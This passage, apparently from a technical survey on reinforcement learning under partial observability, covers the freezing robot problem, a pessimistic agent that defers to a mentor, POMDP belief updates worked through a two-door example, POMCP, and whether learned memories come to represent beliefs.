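
### The freezing robot

Waiting is harmless in the two-door problem but can be a serious drawback elsewhere. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studies robots that have to cross dense crowds. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes the "freezing robot problem" that affects them. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classes every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres, although a workable path usually exists.

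One cause is that the area a person could occupy grows quickly with time. If the robot's only information about a person's movement is a top walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, that person could be anywhere within about 7 square metres after one second and about 64 after three. The possible positions of a few people can therefore cover a whole hall. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an "uncertainty explosion", in which overly cautious predictions together block every possible movement.

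Better predictions alone do not solve the problem. The same paper cites earlier arguments that a robot without a model of how people and robots cooperate can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person will go. People in a crowd make room for one another. A planner that treats their paths as fixed finds no gap, because the gap would open only after the robot started to move. Trautman (2017) adds in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* that modelling the person and the robot independently can make a planner either overcautious or overaggressive.

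Part of the problem is therefore what the model leaves out, and extra caution cannot fix that. A robot that stands still in a moving crowd may also become a hazard. Some later systems try to prevent freezing. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where the robot might freeze or get in people's way and steers it around that area. The paper reports over 80% less freezing in challenging scenarios.

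### A pessimist with a mentor

A cautious agent could also ask for help when it has no safe option. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealised agent that does this and prove that it can avoid disasters its designers never described.

The agent starts with a set of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how observations and rewards follow from its actions. The set can be infinite, and the models need not have the Markov property. The agent assigns each model a probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it takes models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case expected reward across those models.

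For example, suppose one model has probability 0.7, another 0.27 and a third 0.03. A bold policy is worth 0.9 under the first model and 0.1 under the second, while a careful policy is worth 0.5 and 0.4. With β = 0.6, the agent considers only the first model and chooses the bold policy. With β = 0.95, it considers the first two and chooses the careful one. It doesn't consider the third model in either case, whatever that model predicts.

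The mentor can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over whenever the agent's worst-case value is zero, which means every option might be disastrous. The agent gets missing information whenever it sees the mentor act, although Fang and colleagues write that existing methods of both families cannot get such information from a person.

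Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. Their main safety result is that, if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given unprecedented event, though the mentor might.

The proof uses a hypothetical twin of the true world that behaves identically until the event happens, after which every reward is zero. Until then, no observation can distinguish the twin from the true world, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant. If β is high enough, the twin is always among the models that the agent considers, so any policy that would immediately cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another policy or defers to the mentor.

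The agent can still do more than copy the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth one half. The agent learns to take the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. It can compare the two actions freely because the mentor has taken both.

The assumptions are demanding. The true world must be among the agent's models, and the mentor's policy must be among its models of the mentor. Real rewards must always stay above some positive minimum. A program must also be able to check, within the time and memory limits that define the set of models, whether the event has happened. So the "unknown unknowns" of the title are unknown to the designers, but the agent already has models in which they matter. The proof would not cover an event that none of the agent's models could represent. The agent also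 keeps a full Bayesian belief about its world, so it belongs to the second of Fang and colleagues' families at least as much as to the first.

Choosing β is also difficult. The chance of failure is at most (1 − β)/(*c**w*), where *w* is the true world's starting probability and *c* is the twin's probability divided by the true world's. If both *w* and *c* are 0.01, limiting the risk to 1% requires β = 0.999999. The value of *c* depends on the event, and designers cannot calculate it for a disaster they cannot describe. They can make β very high and hope that it is enough, but more pessimism can also do harm. Cohen and Hutter mention Gaskett's 2003 experimental finding that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. An agent that respects precedent will also avoid unprecedented successes, such as a new cure, unless the mentor achieves them first.

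This agent can run only with very simple sets of models. Its performance results describe only the long run and give no limit on how long it will need its mentor. Cohen and Hutter explain that general guarantees on total losses are impossible because an environment may contain traps, which are mistakes that no later action can repair. Until the agent has learned enough, its safety depends largely on a mentor who knows where the traps are or at least habitually avoids them.

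## How does a belief state work, and what does it buy?

An agent can keep an exact belief and still plan badly. The QMDP agent did this in the two-door problem, where it waited forever because it never considered how its belief might change. Kaelbling and colleagues divide a POMDP agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief after each action and observation, and a policy, which picks the next action from the belief. The state estimator is simple to write down, but most of the difficulty and most of the benefit come from the policy.

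### Updating the belief

Suppose the agent has belief *b*, takes action *a* and observes *o*. It needs a new probability *b′*(*s′*) for every state *s′* that the world could now be in. Bayes' rule gives

*b′*(*s′*) = Pr(*o* | *s′*, *a*) × Pr(*s′* | *b*, *a*) / Pr(*o* | *b*, *a*).

The POMDP's own functions supply the right-hand side. The first factor is the observation function *O*. The second is the chance of reaching *s′* from wherever the agent might have been, which comes from the transition function *T*:

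*b′*(*s′*) = *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) × Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *b*(*s*) / Pr(*o* | *b*, *a*), summed over the old states *s*.

The agent updates its belief in three steps. It predicts how probable each state is after its action, multiplies each probability by how likely that state was to produce the observation, and divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1.

The four-square corridor shows all three. The goal is the third square, the other three look alike, and a move slips in the opposite direction one time in ten. The agent starts in one of the look-alike squares, moves east and does not see the goal:

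| Step | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Predict | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Weight by "no goal seen" | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Normalise | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |

If the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief becomes 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now probably in the fourth square and should go west. This explains why the rule "east, east, west" did so well for an agent that could only count its moves.

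In the two-door problem the prize never moves, so the prediction step changes nothing. A look that indicates the left door multiplies the probability of "left" by 0.85 and the probability of "right" by 0.15. From an even start, this gives 0.85 for the left door. A second look with the same result raises that to 0.7225/(0.7225 + 0.0225), or 0.970, while the opposite result returns it to exactly 0.5.

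### Why the belief can replace the history

The update formula uses only the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation. The chance of each future observation and the expected reward of each action also depend on the past only through the belief. So if two histories lead to the same belief, the agent faces the same prospects after either, and it can forget which one occurred. Statisticians call such a summary of the past a sufficient statistic.

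For example, an agent that has looked three times and seen "left", "right" and "left" has the same belief as an agent that has looked once and seen "left". In this problem, the belief depends only on how many more looks have indicated one door than the other.

The most likely state alone is not a sufficient statistic, because it is the same for an agent that is 51% sure of the left door and one that is 99% sure.

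Because the belief has the Markov property, the agent can treat the POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. The reward for an action in this "belief MDP" is its average reward over the states, weighted by the belief. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this may look strange, since the agent seems to earn reward just for believing it is in a good state. They answer that a belief computed from a correct model gives the true probability of being in each state, so the average is the reward the agent should expect. This argument fails if the model is wrong.

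### Planning over beliefs

The best achievable value from a belief *b* satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation in terms of the values of the situations that may follow:

*V*(*b*) = max over *a* of [ Σ *b*(*s*) *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ Pr(*o* | *b*, *a*) *V*(*b′*) ],

where the first sum is over states, the second is over observations, and *b′* is the updated belief after action *a* and observation *o*. In words, the agent adds the expected immediate reward to the discounted value of the belief it will have next, averaged over everything it might observe.

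This equation replaces QMDP's *V*(*s′*) with *V*(*b′*), the value to an agent that knows only what it will have learned after the observation. If a look reports a door at random, the belief stays at 0.5, so the look adds no value and the equation still subtracts the penalty of 1.

The equation is hard to solve directly because there are infinitely many beliefs, even with two states. But if the agent has a limited number of steps left, the value function has a convenient shape. A plan for those steps is a "policy tree", which specifies a first action, then a second action for each possible observation, and so on. Each tree has a fixed expected value in each state. Its value at a belief is the average of these values, weighted by the belief, so its graph is a straight line with two states and a plane with three. The agent picks the best tree for its belief, so with two states the value function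 follows whichever line is highest at each belief.

Let *p* be the probability that the prize is on the left. With one action remaining, opening the left door is worth 30*p* − 20, opening the right door is worth 10 − 30*p*, and waiting is worth 0. The value of the best action therefore falls from 10 to 0 as *p* rises from 0 to one third, stays at 0 until *p* reaches two thirds, then rises back to 10 at *p* = 1.

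With two actions remaining, there are five pieces. At the two ends, the agent opens a door immediately. In the middle, it looks and then opens the door the look indicates, which is worth 3.95 whatever *p* is. The other two pieces cover the beliefs in between. At *p* = 0.8, for instance, the agent should look, then open the left door if the look indicates it and wait otherwise. This is worth 4.58, compared with 4 for opening the left door immediately.

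The maximum of several straight lines is piecewise linear and convex, meaning that it sags in the middle and rises towards the edges. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that it sags because an agent with a belief in the middle is too uncertain to choose an action that suits the true state. Convexity also explains why the value of information is never negative. If an observation may move the belief from 0.5 to either 0.85 or 0.15, the average value of the two new beliefs cannot be lower than the value at 0.5.

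With no limit on the number of steps, the value function is still convex but may need infinitely many pieces. Planning over a large enough finite number of steps approximates it as closely as the designer likes. In the two-door problem, an agent that plans 66 steps ahead loses at most 0.01, because by then the discount has reduced a prize of 10 to less than that.

### The best policy for the two doors

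Only a few beliefs matter for an agent that starts at 0.5. By symmetry, the agent only needs to consider the probability of the door it favours. Opening that door is worth 5.5 when the probability is 0.85 and 9.09 when it is 0.970.

Suppose the agent looks at 0.5 and at 0.85, and opens the door at 0.970. From 0.5, a look always takes it to 0.85 for one door or the other. From 0.85, the next look agrees with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, and otherwise the agent is back where it started. So

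*V*(0.5) = −1 + 0.9 × *V*(0.85)

*V*(0.85) = −1 + 0.9 × [0.745 × 9.09 + 0.255 × *V*(0.5)].

The solution is *V*(0.5) = 4.52 and *V*(0.85) = 6.14. To check that no other action does better, compare each one, assuming that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards:

| Probability of the favoured door | Open it | Look | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5 | **4.52** | 4.07 |
| 0.85 | 5.5 | **6.14** | 5.52 |
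| 0.970 | **9.09** | 7.28 | 8.18 |

The best policy is therefore to look until one door has been named two more times than the other, then open it. This takes 2.7 looks on average.

This is the same rule as requiring 95% confidence, except that nobody had to choose the threshold, because it follows from the rewards, the discount factor and the accuracy of the observations.

Keeping a belief gives a modest gain over the memoryless rule, which earns 3.95. An agent that saw the prize could earn 10. Most of the remaining gap comes from the unreliable looks, and no planner can remove that part.

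Kaelbling and colleagues find the same rule for their tiger problem, in which the penalty for opening the wrong door is five times as large. They also show that the agent doesn't have to keep a belief while it acts. The solution can be compiled into a "plan graph", in which the agent moves from one node to another after each observation. For the tiger problem, this graph is a counter, but it can grow quickly. If listening is right only 65% of the time instead of 85%, the agent needs a lead of five. There is no known general limit on the size of a plan graph.

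### The value of information

At a belief of 0.85, the agent looks again even though it already expects to gain 5.5 by opening the door. It does so because of the value of information, which here is the average value of the agent's situation after one more look, minus the most it can expect to gain without looking again.

After another look, the agent has a 74.5% chance of having a belief of 0.970, which is worth 9.09, and a 25.5% chance of being back at 0.5, which is worth 4.52. The average is 7.93, so the information is worth 7.93 − 5.5 = 2.43. The look has a penalty of 1, and the one-step delay takes away a tenth of 7.93. Together they subtract 1.79, which leaves a gain of 0.64, the difference between 6.14 and 5.5 in the table.

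At a belief of 0.970, the information from another look adds only 0.11 to the expected reward, while the expected reward lost by looking has risen to 1.92. A contrary result would only return the belief to 0.85, where the agent would look again rather than open the other door.

The Bellman equation already includes this calculation, so the agent does not carry it out as a separate step. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that most actions both gather information and are useful in other ways, and a POMDP does not label them as one or the other. For example, stopping to ask the way also delays a robot's arrival, and if it drives on instead, it may find out that it has entered a dead end when it crashes.

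### The price of an exact solution

The number of policy trees grows extremely fast. With four actions and two possible observations, there are 4 trees of one step, 64 of two steps, 16,384 of three and over a billion of four. Most of them are not the best choice at any belief, so an exact solver can discard them. The "witness" algorithm of Kaelbling and colleagues avoids building most of them. It starts with one tree and uses linear programming to search for a belief at which another tree would do better. If it finds one, it adds the best tree for that belief and searches again.

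This helps only when the number of useful trees stays small. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-complete when the agent sees only part of the state. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the problem's size, however long it takes. They are even less likely than NP-complete problems to have a fast algorithm. If the agent sees the full state, the same task takes polynomial time.

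Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that it is probably impossible, in general, to do the hard computation in advance and give the agent a quick rule to follow, even with unlimited time for the advance work. Considering only small policies makes the problem easier, but it remains hard. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, computing the expected reward of a given small policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE, and finding the best small policy is harder still.

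These results apply to a limited number of steps. With an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether some policy collects more than a given amount of reward. The proof adapts an older result about machines that change state at random as they read a string of symbols. No algorithm can always determine whether some string makes such a machine accept with a probability above a given threshold. An agent choosing a sequence of actions without observations faces much the same problem as someone choosing the string.

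For discounted problems, an algorithm can still get as close to the best value as the designer wants by planning over a long enough finite horizon, although it cannot always determine whether the best value is above or below an exact threshold. In practice, the bigger obstacle is the time needed to plan over even a moderate horizon.

### Point-based solvers and particle filters

The complexity results describe the worst case, which practical solvers approximate to avoid. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) distinguishes two sources of difficulty. With *n* states, the planner must reason about an *n*-dimensional belief (the "curse of dimensionality"), and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon (the "curse of history").

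Point-based solvers such as PBVI, HSVI and SARSOP compute values only at a sample of beliefs that the agent might reach. At each sampled belief, the solver tries every action, works out the belief that would follow each observation, and picks the best known plan for that next belief. For each action, it joins these plans into a tree, then keeps the tree with the highest value at the sampled belief. A tree's value is linear in the belief, so the solver can calculate it for any other belief, and a plan found at one point can be used at nearby beliefs.

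In the two-door problem, a solver would find the exact policy using only five belief points, which are 0.5 and, for each door, 0.85 and 0.970. Large problems have far more reachable beliefs, and the solver's sample may miss important ones.

A point-based solver still needs to update beliefs, which can be too slow with millions of states. A particle filter replaces the list of probabilities with a collection of sampled states, called particles. If the prize is behind the left door in 850 of 1,000 particles, the agent assigns that door a probability of 0.85.

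Silver and Veness use a simple filter. After a real action and observation, it picks a particle at random and runs a simulator from that state with the same action. If the simulated observation matches the real one, it keeps the resulting state; otherwise it discards it. It repeats this until it has enough particles. If a look indicates the left door, the filter keeps about 85% of the particles with the prize on the left and 15% of the others, as Bayes' rule requires.

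The filter can fail when the belief gives the true state a low probability. If the belief gives the left door a probability of 0.970, a hundred particles drawn from it will include none for the right door about 5% of the time. No later look can then restore the missing possibility, because the prize never moves and every particle has it on the left. This is called particle deprivation. In their larger problems, Silver and Veness counter it by altering some particles at random, for example by swapping the positions of two hidden ships, and keeping only changes that satisfy the problem's constraints.

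### How POMCP plans

Silver and Veness combine this filter with Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates actions by simulating many possible futures. Their algorithm is called POMCP (Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning). It plans afresh before each action and builds a tree whose nodes are histories. Each node records how often the search has visited it and the average reward that followed. One round of planning works as follows:

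1. Draw a particle from the current belief and treat it as the true state for one simulation.
2. At each history already in the tree, choose the action with the highest value of *V*(*ha*) + *c*√(log *N*(*h*)/*N*(*ha*)). Here *V*(*ha*) is the average reward after taking action *a* at history *h*, *N* counts visits, and *c* sets how much the search explores.
3. Give the state and action to the simulator, which returns a new state, an observation and a reward. Follow the branch for that observation.
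4. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it. Complete the simulation with a simple policy, such as random actions, until the discount makes further rewards negligible.
5. Update the averages and counts at every node on the path, and store the simulated state at each history it passed through.
6. Repeat from step 1 until time runs out. Take the real action with the best average, receive the real observation and make the matching node the new root. The states stored there are the new belief, and the algorithm discards the rest of the tree.

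The second term in step 2 keeps the search from abandoning an action too early. After 100 visits to a history, an action tried 4 times gets a bonus of 1.07*c*, while one tried 90 times gets 0.23*c*.

POMCP avoids QMDP's mistake, even though each simulation has a definite hidden state, because its tree branches on observations and not on states. In the two-door problem, all the simulations in which the first look indicated the left door reach the same node. The search cannot choose one action there for the simulations with the prize on the left and another for the rest. About 85% of the simulations at that node have the prize on the left, so opening the left door gives an average reward of about 5.5.

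Silver and Veness prove that the values in POMCP's search tree converge to the optimal values for any finite horizon if the belief at the root is correct. POMCP needs only a simulator that it can run from any state, without access to the probabilities inside it.

They compare it with other planners on Rocksample, in which a Mars rover must work out which rocks are valuable, sample them and leave the map. The figures are average discounted rewards:

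| Problem size | SARSOP | POMCP | Simulations without a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,544 states | 21.39 | 20.71 | 9.46 |
| 247,808 states | 21.56 | 20.01 | 8.70 |
| 7,372,800 states | Could not run | 15.32 | 7.56 |

POMCP planned for one second per action, while SARSOP planned for about 1,000 seconds in advance. With four seconds per action, POMCP matched SARSOP on the middle problem. SARSOP also had a compact description of the problem's structure, which POMCP did not use, but POMCP had hints about which actions to prefer. POMCP is therefore no better than SARSOP where both can run, and its advantage is that it still works where SARSOP can't.

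POMCP also played a version of Pac-Man with limited senses and about 10^56 states. Without any hints, it scored 260, compared with 130 for simulations without a tree. In Battleship, though, the tree helped only slightly because most shots had similar expected values and the results varied a lot.

### Beliefs from camera images

POMCP's filter needs simulated observations to match real ones, which is unworkable when the observations are photographs. Two pictures of the same traffic light are almost never identical, and nobody can write down the probability of every possible picture. In *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem with an image classifier.

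The belief update needs the probability of the image given the state. A classifier gives the reverse, the probability of the state given the image. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

Pr(image | state) = Pr(state | image) × Pr(image) / Pr(state).

The probability of the image is the same for every state, so it cancels when the agent normalises. Schäfers and colleagues also assume that all visual states are equally likely before the agent sees the image, so Pr(state) cancels too. The agent can then multiply its predicted belief by the classifier's output and normalise. They prove that this gives the exact belief if the classifier is perfect. The equal-probability assumption matters because a classifier trained mostly on red lights may favour red when a picture is unclear, and the agent would then count the frequency of red lights twice.

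Their main version uses HSVI as its planner. They test it on a car at a junction, on a grid where photographs of flowers identify the squares, and on a slippery frozen lake seen from above:

| Method | Junction | Flower grid | Frozen lake (8 × 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that always knows the visual state | −3.32 | 57.8 | 0.31 |
| Belief built from all images so far | −3.57 | 56.6 | 0.31 |
| Same planner, latest classification used as the belief | −3.41 | 45.1 | 0.31 |
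| DQN with a few recent images | −6.35 | 34.5 | 0.01 |
| Same planner, images ignored | −15.4 | 24.3 | 0.23 |

Comparing the second and third rows shows most clearly how much a belief helps, since both use the same kind of planner and a classifier. The belief adds 11.5 points on the flower grid and nothing on the other two tasks. Schäfers and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to the classifier, which makes more mistakes with flowers, so the agent benefits from checking each classification against its previous belief and its knowledge of how it moved. When one picture nearly always reveals the state, remembering earlier pictures helps little.

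The comparison with DQN is less informative because the belief planners knew the dynamics of each task, while DQN had to learn them from at most 300,000 steps of experience.

A version that used POMCP did much worse, scoring −15.7 at the junction and 30.8 on the flower grid, despite having up to 600 seconds per step. Schäfers and colleagues blame an inefficient implementation, and report that the particle filter tracked the true belief accurately. By their figures, this version does slightly worse than ignoring the images at the junction, although they write that it does better on every task. The POMCP scores are averages over only ten episodes.

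They then added noise to the pictures. The belief-based agents generally lost reward more slowly than the others, but did worst at the junction, where the classifier was often confidently wrong about noisy images. Because the update multiplies the agent's belief by the classifier's probabilities, one such error can reverse a strong belief. If an agent is 97% sure of the left door and the classifier then gives the right door a probability of 99.9%, the agent's belief in the left door falls to 3%.

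Schäfers and colleagues tried two remedies based on estimates of the classifier's uncertainty. The agent can ignore a classification when the estimated uncertainty exceeds a threshold, or blend it with equal probabilities for all classes, weighted in proportion to that uncertainty. A strict threshold helped at the junction when noise was high but hurt on the flower grid. They suggest that an uncertain classification may still narrow the flower down to a few species, which is much better than no information. Neither remedy can catch an error that the classifier makes with full confidence.

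### What the agent must know in advance

All of these methods start from a model that somebody has already built:

| What the agent needs | In the two-door problem | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| The possible states | Prize on the left or on the right | Nothing in these methods |
| The transition model | The prize never moves | A simulator, for POMCP |
| The observation model | A look is right 85% of the time | A simulator, or labelled images and a classifier |
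| The rewards | +10, −20, −1 and 0 | A simulator that returns rewards |
| A starting belief | 50–50 | A sample of starting states |

With a simulator, the designer doesn't have to write out the probabilities, but someone still has to make the simulator behave like the real world. Schäfers and colleagues use a classifier to replace only the visual part of the observation model. They assume that the agent already knows the dynamics and how its other sensors behave.

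Errors in the model produce errors in the belief. Suppose the looks in the two-door problem are right 65% of the time, but the agent's model says 85%. When one door has two more looks in its favor than the other, the agent is 97% sure of it, while the true probability is 78%. Opening that door is then worth 3.3 on average, not the 9.09 the agent expects. Over the whole problem, the agent expects to earn 4.52 but loses 0.73 on average. With looks this unreliable, the best policy is to wait and earn 0.

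The agent may never notice this mistake, because its belief covers only the location of the prize and not the accuracy of its looks. If the designer suspects that the looks are less reliable, the agent can also keep and update a belief over several complete models. If nobody can write down a model, the remaining option is to train a memory from experience and hope that it learns to serve the same purpose as a belief.

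## Does a learned memory amount to a belief?

An exact belief update needs transition and observation models, which deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) rarely has. A neural network with a memory can replace that update. The memory can hold the same information as a belief, but whether it does depends largely on whether the designer trains the network only to earn reward or trains it to predict something, such as the next camera image or the hidden state.

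### Memory trained only for reward

A recurrent network reads its inputs one step at a time and passes a vector of numbers from each step to the next. Researchers call this vector the network's hidden state, but "memory vector" avoids confusion with the hidden state of the world. If *h* is the old memory vector, *a* the latest action and *o* the new observation, the new vector is

*h′* = *u*(*h*, *a*, *o*).

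The belief update has the same form, with *b* in place of *h*, but Bayes' rule fixes it, whereas training determines the memory update *u*. In recurrent Q-learning, for example, the network computes a value for each action from its memory vector. The usual Q-learning corrections also pass back through earlier steps, so they change what the network stores.

A very small memory is enough for the two-door problem. Like the plan graph for the tiger problem, the network can be a simple counter that opens a door once the looks favoring that door outnumber those favoring the other by two. It then acts exactly like the best belief-based agent without computing a probability.

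If the looks become less accurate, a designer can correct the accuracy value in the belief-based agent's model and plan again, but the trained counter will keep opening a door at a lead of two until someone retrains it.

Fang and colleagues cite two 2021 papers for the first family, one by Meng, Gorbet and Kulić and one by Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov. In both, the policy and the critic, the network that estimates how good an action is, have a memory. Meng's team tested simulated robots with noisy observations and with observations that were sometimes missing. According to Jeen and colleagues, Ni's team mainly found that a well-implemented standard recurrent policy and critic could outperform methods specialised for one kind of partial observability.

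### What the memory vector contains

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tested whether such networks learn something like a belief, using two groups of problems with known models. In the T-Mazes, an agent has to remember a sign from the start of a corridor until it reaches the junction. The Mountain Hike problems have continuous states. The researchers trained five types of recurrent network by recurrent Q-learning, without showing them the belief. At intervals during training, they calculated the true belief for a set of histories, using a particle filter for the continuous problems, and compared it with the network's memory vector.

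They measured the mutual information between memory vectors and beliefs, which is the average of log[*p*(*h*, *b*)/(*p*(*h*)*p*(*b*))] over pairs of the two. It is zero if they are independent. After one look in the two-door problem, the probability of "left" is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.15, so the mutual information is one bit if the memory records the result of the look and zero if it doesn't.

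Lambrechts and colleagues report that the mutual information between the networks' memory and the belief rose during training when the belief concerned variables that mattered for the task, and fell when it concerned irrelevant ones. Agents whose networks reached higher mutual information also earned more reward.

This is good evidence that training for reward can produce a memory with much of the content of a belief, but it does not show that the network stores a probability distribution. The belief is a function of the history, so a memory that recorded the whole history would share as much information with the belief as any memory could. The fall in shared information for irrelevant variables is evidence against the memory being such a record, since a complete record would keep that information.

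The measurement also depends on how the agent behaves. An agent that never looks always has a belief of 0.5, so its memory can share no information with the belief, however good the network is. If the agent learns to look during training, the mutual information can rise because there is now something to remember. The link between information and reward is also a correlation, so to show that a network uses the information, an experimenter would have to alter the memory vector and check whether the agent's actions changed as expected from the belief.

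Other studies give similar evidence. Lambrechts and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Mikulik and others in which agents faced a new, randomly drawn MDP in each episode. A trained network's memory could be converted into the summary used by the optimal policy, and vice versa, with little error. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Pinto and colleagues (2023) explore the same idea as an explanation of how animals learn to predict rewards.

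These measurements strengthen the case against classifying recurrent policies as methods that ignore what is unknown. Fang and colleagues are right that such agents "do not explicitly model unseen information", because training does not require the network to produce a probability. But their classification fits the way these agents are trained better than it fits what the agents learn to store.

### Memory for tasks not yet known

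A memory that discards what the current task does not need may be useless for the next one. Jeen and colleagues study zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which the agent first learns from recorded experience that contains no rewards. It then receives a new task, described by the rewards for at most about 10,000 recorded situations, and must act without further training.

The starting point is a method with two networks. A forward network summarises where the agent will spend its time if it follows a given policy, and a backward network summarises each situation it might reach. The product of the two summaries predicts how much discounted time the agent will spend in that situation. To identify a new task, the method multiplies the backward summary of each labelled situation by its reward and averages the results.

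Partial observability can cause two separate failures. The agent misjudges what its actions will lead to if the forward network sees only part of the state, and misjudges which situations the new task rewards if the backward network does. Jeen and colleagues gave each network and the policy a recurrent memory covering 32 steps.

The experiments used simulated walking and running robots whose observations were noisy or dropped out 20% of the time. The original method, which has no memory, scored less than half as much as a version with full observations in five of six cases. On two of the three robots, the recurrent version scored higher than a version that stacked the four most recent observations and actions, and on the third they did about equally well. On the four-legged robot, the recurrent version scored close to the version with full observations.

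They also trained agents on bodies with 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal mass and damping, then tested them at 1 and 2 times normal. Stacking recent observations did worse than having no memory in five of six settings, so more history is not enough by itself. The recurrent version matched or beat the alternatives throughout. Replacing its memory with a transformer or a structured state-space model, two newer sequence models, reduced performance, and training collapsed when both the forward and backward networks used them.

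These results show that memory helps, but Jeen and colleagues did not compare memory with a true belief. They also used data from an algorithm designed to explore as widely as possible. They expect their method to struggle with recordings from a robot that moved in only a few ways, since such data may not show how the robot's world works.

### Memory trained to predict

Training a network to predict encourages it to store information before it has learned which information matters for reward. The best-known design trained this way is the recurrent state-space model, which the PlaNet and Dreamer agents use to learn to control simulated bodies from camera images. *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability* (Islam and Huber, 2026) describes it as a non-linear version of a Kalman filter, a classical method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements.

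The model splits its memory into a deterministic part *h*, which works like an ordinary recurrent network, and a random part *z*, which represents what remains uncertain. Each step works as follows:

1. Update *h* from the previous *h*, the previous *z* and the latest action.
2. Compute the prior *p*(*z* | *h*), a distribution over the new *z* before the model sees the new image.
3. Compute the posterior *q*(*z* | *h*, *o*), a distribution over *z* that also takes the image into account.
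4. Draw a *z* from the posterior, and use it together with *h* to reconstruct the image and predict the reward.

The second and third steps correspond to the prediction and correction steps of a belief update. To simulate a future, the model draws *z* from the prior, without using an image.

Training minimises the sum of three terms:

loss = image error + reward error + KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior is from the prior. It trains the prior to predict what the image will reveal. It should not normally reach zero, because that would mean the agent had learned nothing from the image. If *z* stood for the correct door, the prior before the first look would be 50–50 and the posterior 85–15, so the divergence would be 0.27.

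Islam and Huber explain that this training can go wrong when a single image reveals almost the whole state, as in many standard tests, because the model can then reconstruct the image without learning to predict. The prior remains poor, and so do the imagined futures that depend on it. Reconstruction also trains the model to capture visual details irrelevant to the task. A common partial remedy, KL balancing, adjusts the prior towards the posterior faster than the posterior towards the prior. Islam and Huber also hide random parts of each training image. This improved control on three of four simulated tasks when the model was tested with full images. It made almost no difference on the fourth, where the pole the agent must balance already swings out of view. But very little is hidden in these tasks, so the experiment is better evidence about learning dynamics than about keeping a belief.

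The planner can also waste a good latent belief. PlaNet, like Islam and Huber's agent, samples many fixed sequences of actions, scores each one in the model, and repeatedly resamples around the best. A fixed sequence cannot depend on what the agent will observe. In the two-door problem, "look, then open the left door" scores −1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −5.5, opening a door at once scores −5, and waiting scores 0. The agent waits, learns nothing and waits again. QMDP also waits forever, but for the opposite reason. It assumes that the agent will soon know everything, while a fixed sequence assumes that the agent cannot act on anything it learns. (Dreamer learns a policy inside the model, so its later actions can respond to what happens.)

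The random part *z* can be whatever helps the model predict images and rewards, and it doesn't have to correspond to any real hidden state. *Learning Belief Representations for Partially Observable Deep RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which Fang and colleagues cite for latent beliefs, uses a more direct target. The method assumes that the true state is available during training, as it is in a simulator, but not once the agent is in use. It learns the belief model separately from the policy.

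The true state is a useful training target because a network that predicts it from the history, with the usual logarithmic penalty for errors, does best by giving the correct probabilities. In the two-door problem, the prize would be behind the left door in 85% of the training episodes where the first look indicated that door. The network would therefore minimize its average penalty by answering 0.85, which is the exact belief. This method doesn't require writing down how accurate the looks are, but it does require building a simulator.

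Wang and colleagues report that their algorithm outperforms its baselines, and that existing algorithms get stuck on mediocre policies, especially when the agent has to seek information. *The Wasserstein Believer* (2023) also learns a latent model and a belief update, with theoretical guarantees on their quality that a memory trained only on reward lacks. Uncertainty estimates can still be wrong under either approach.

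### Giving a policy the belief directly

A policy with a learned memory may fail because the memory lacks the right information or because the policy cannot use what the memory contains. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Gupta, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes by giving every policy the same ready-made belief. The paper also gives practical reasons for keeping an explicit belief: engineers can replace a sensor without retraining the policy, and after an accident they can check whether the belief or the decision was at fault.

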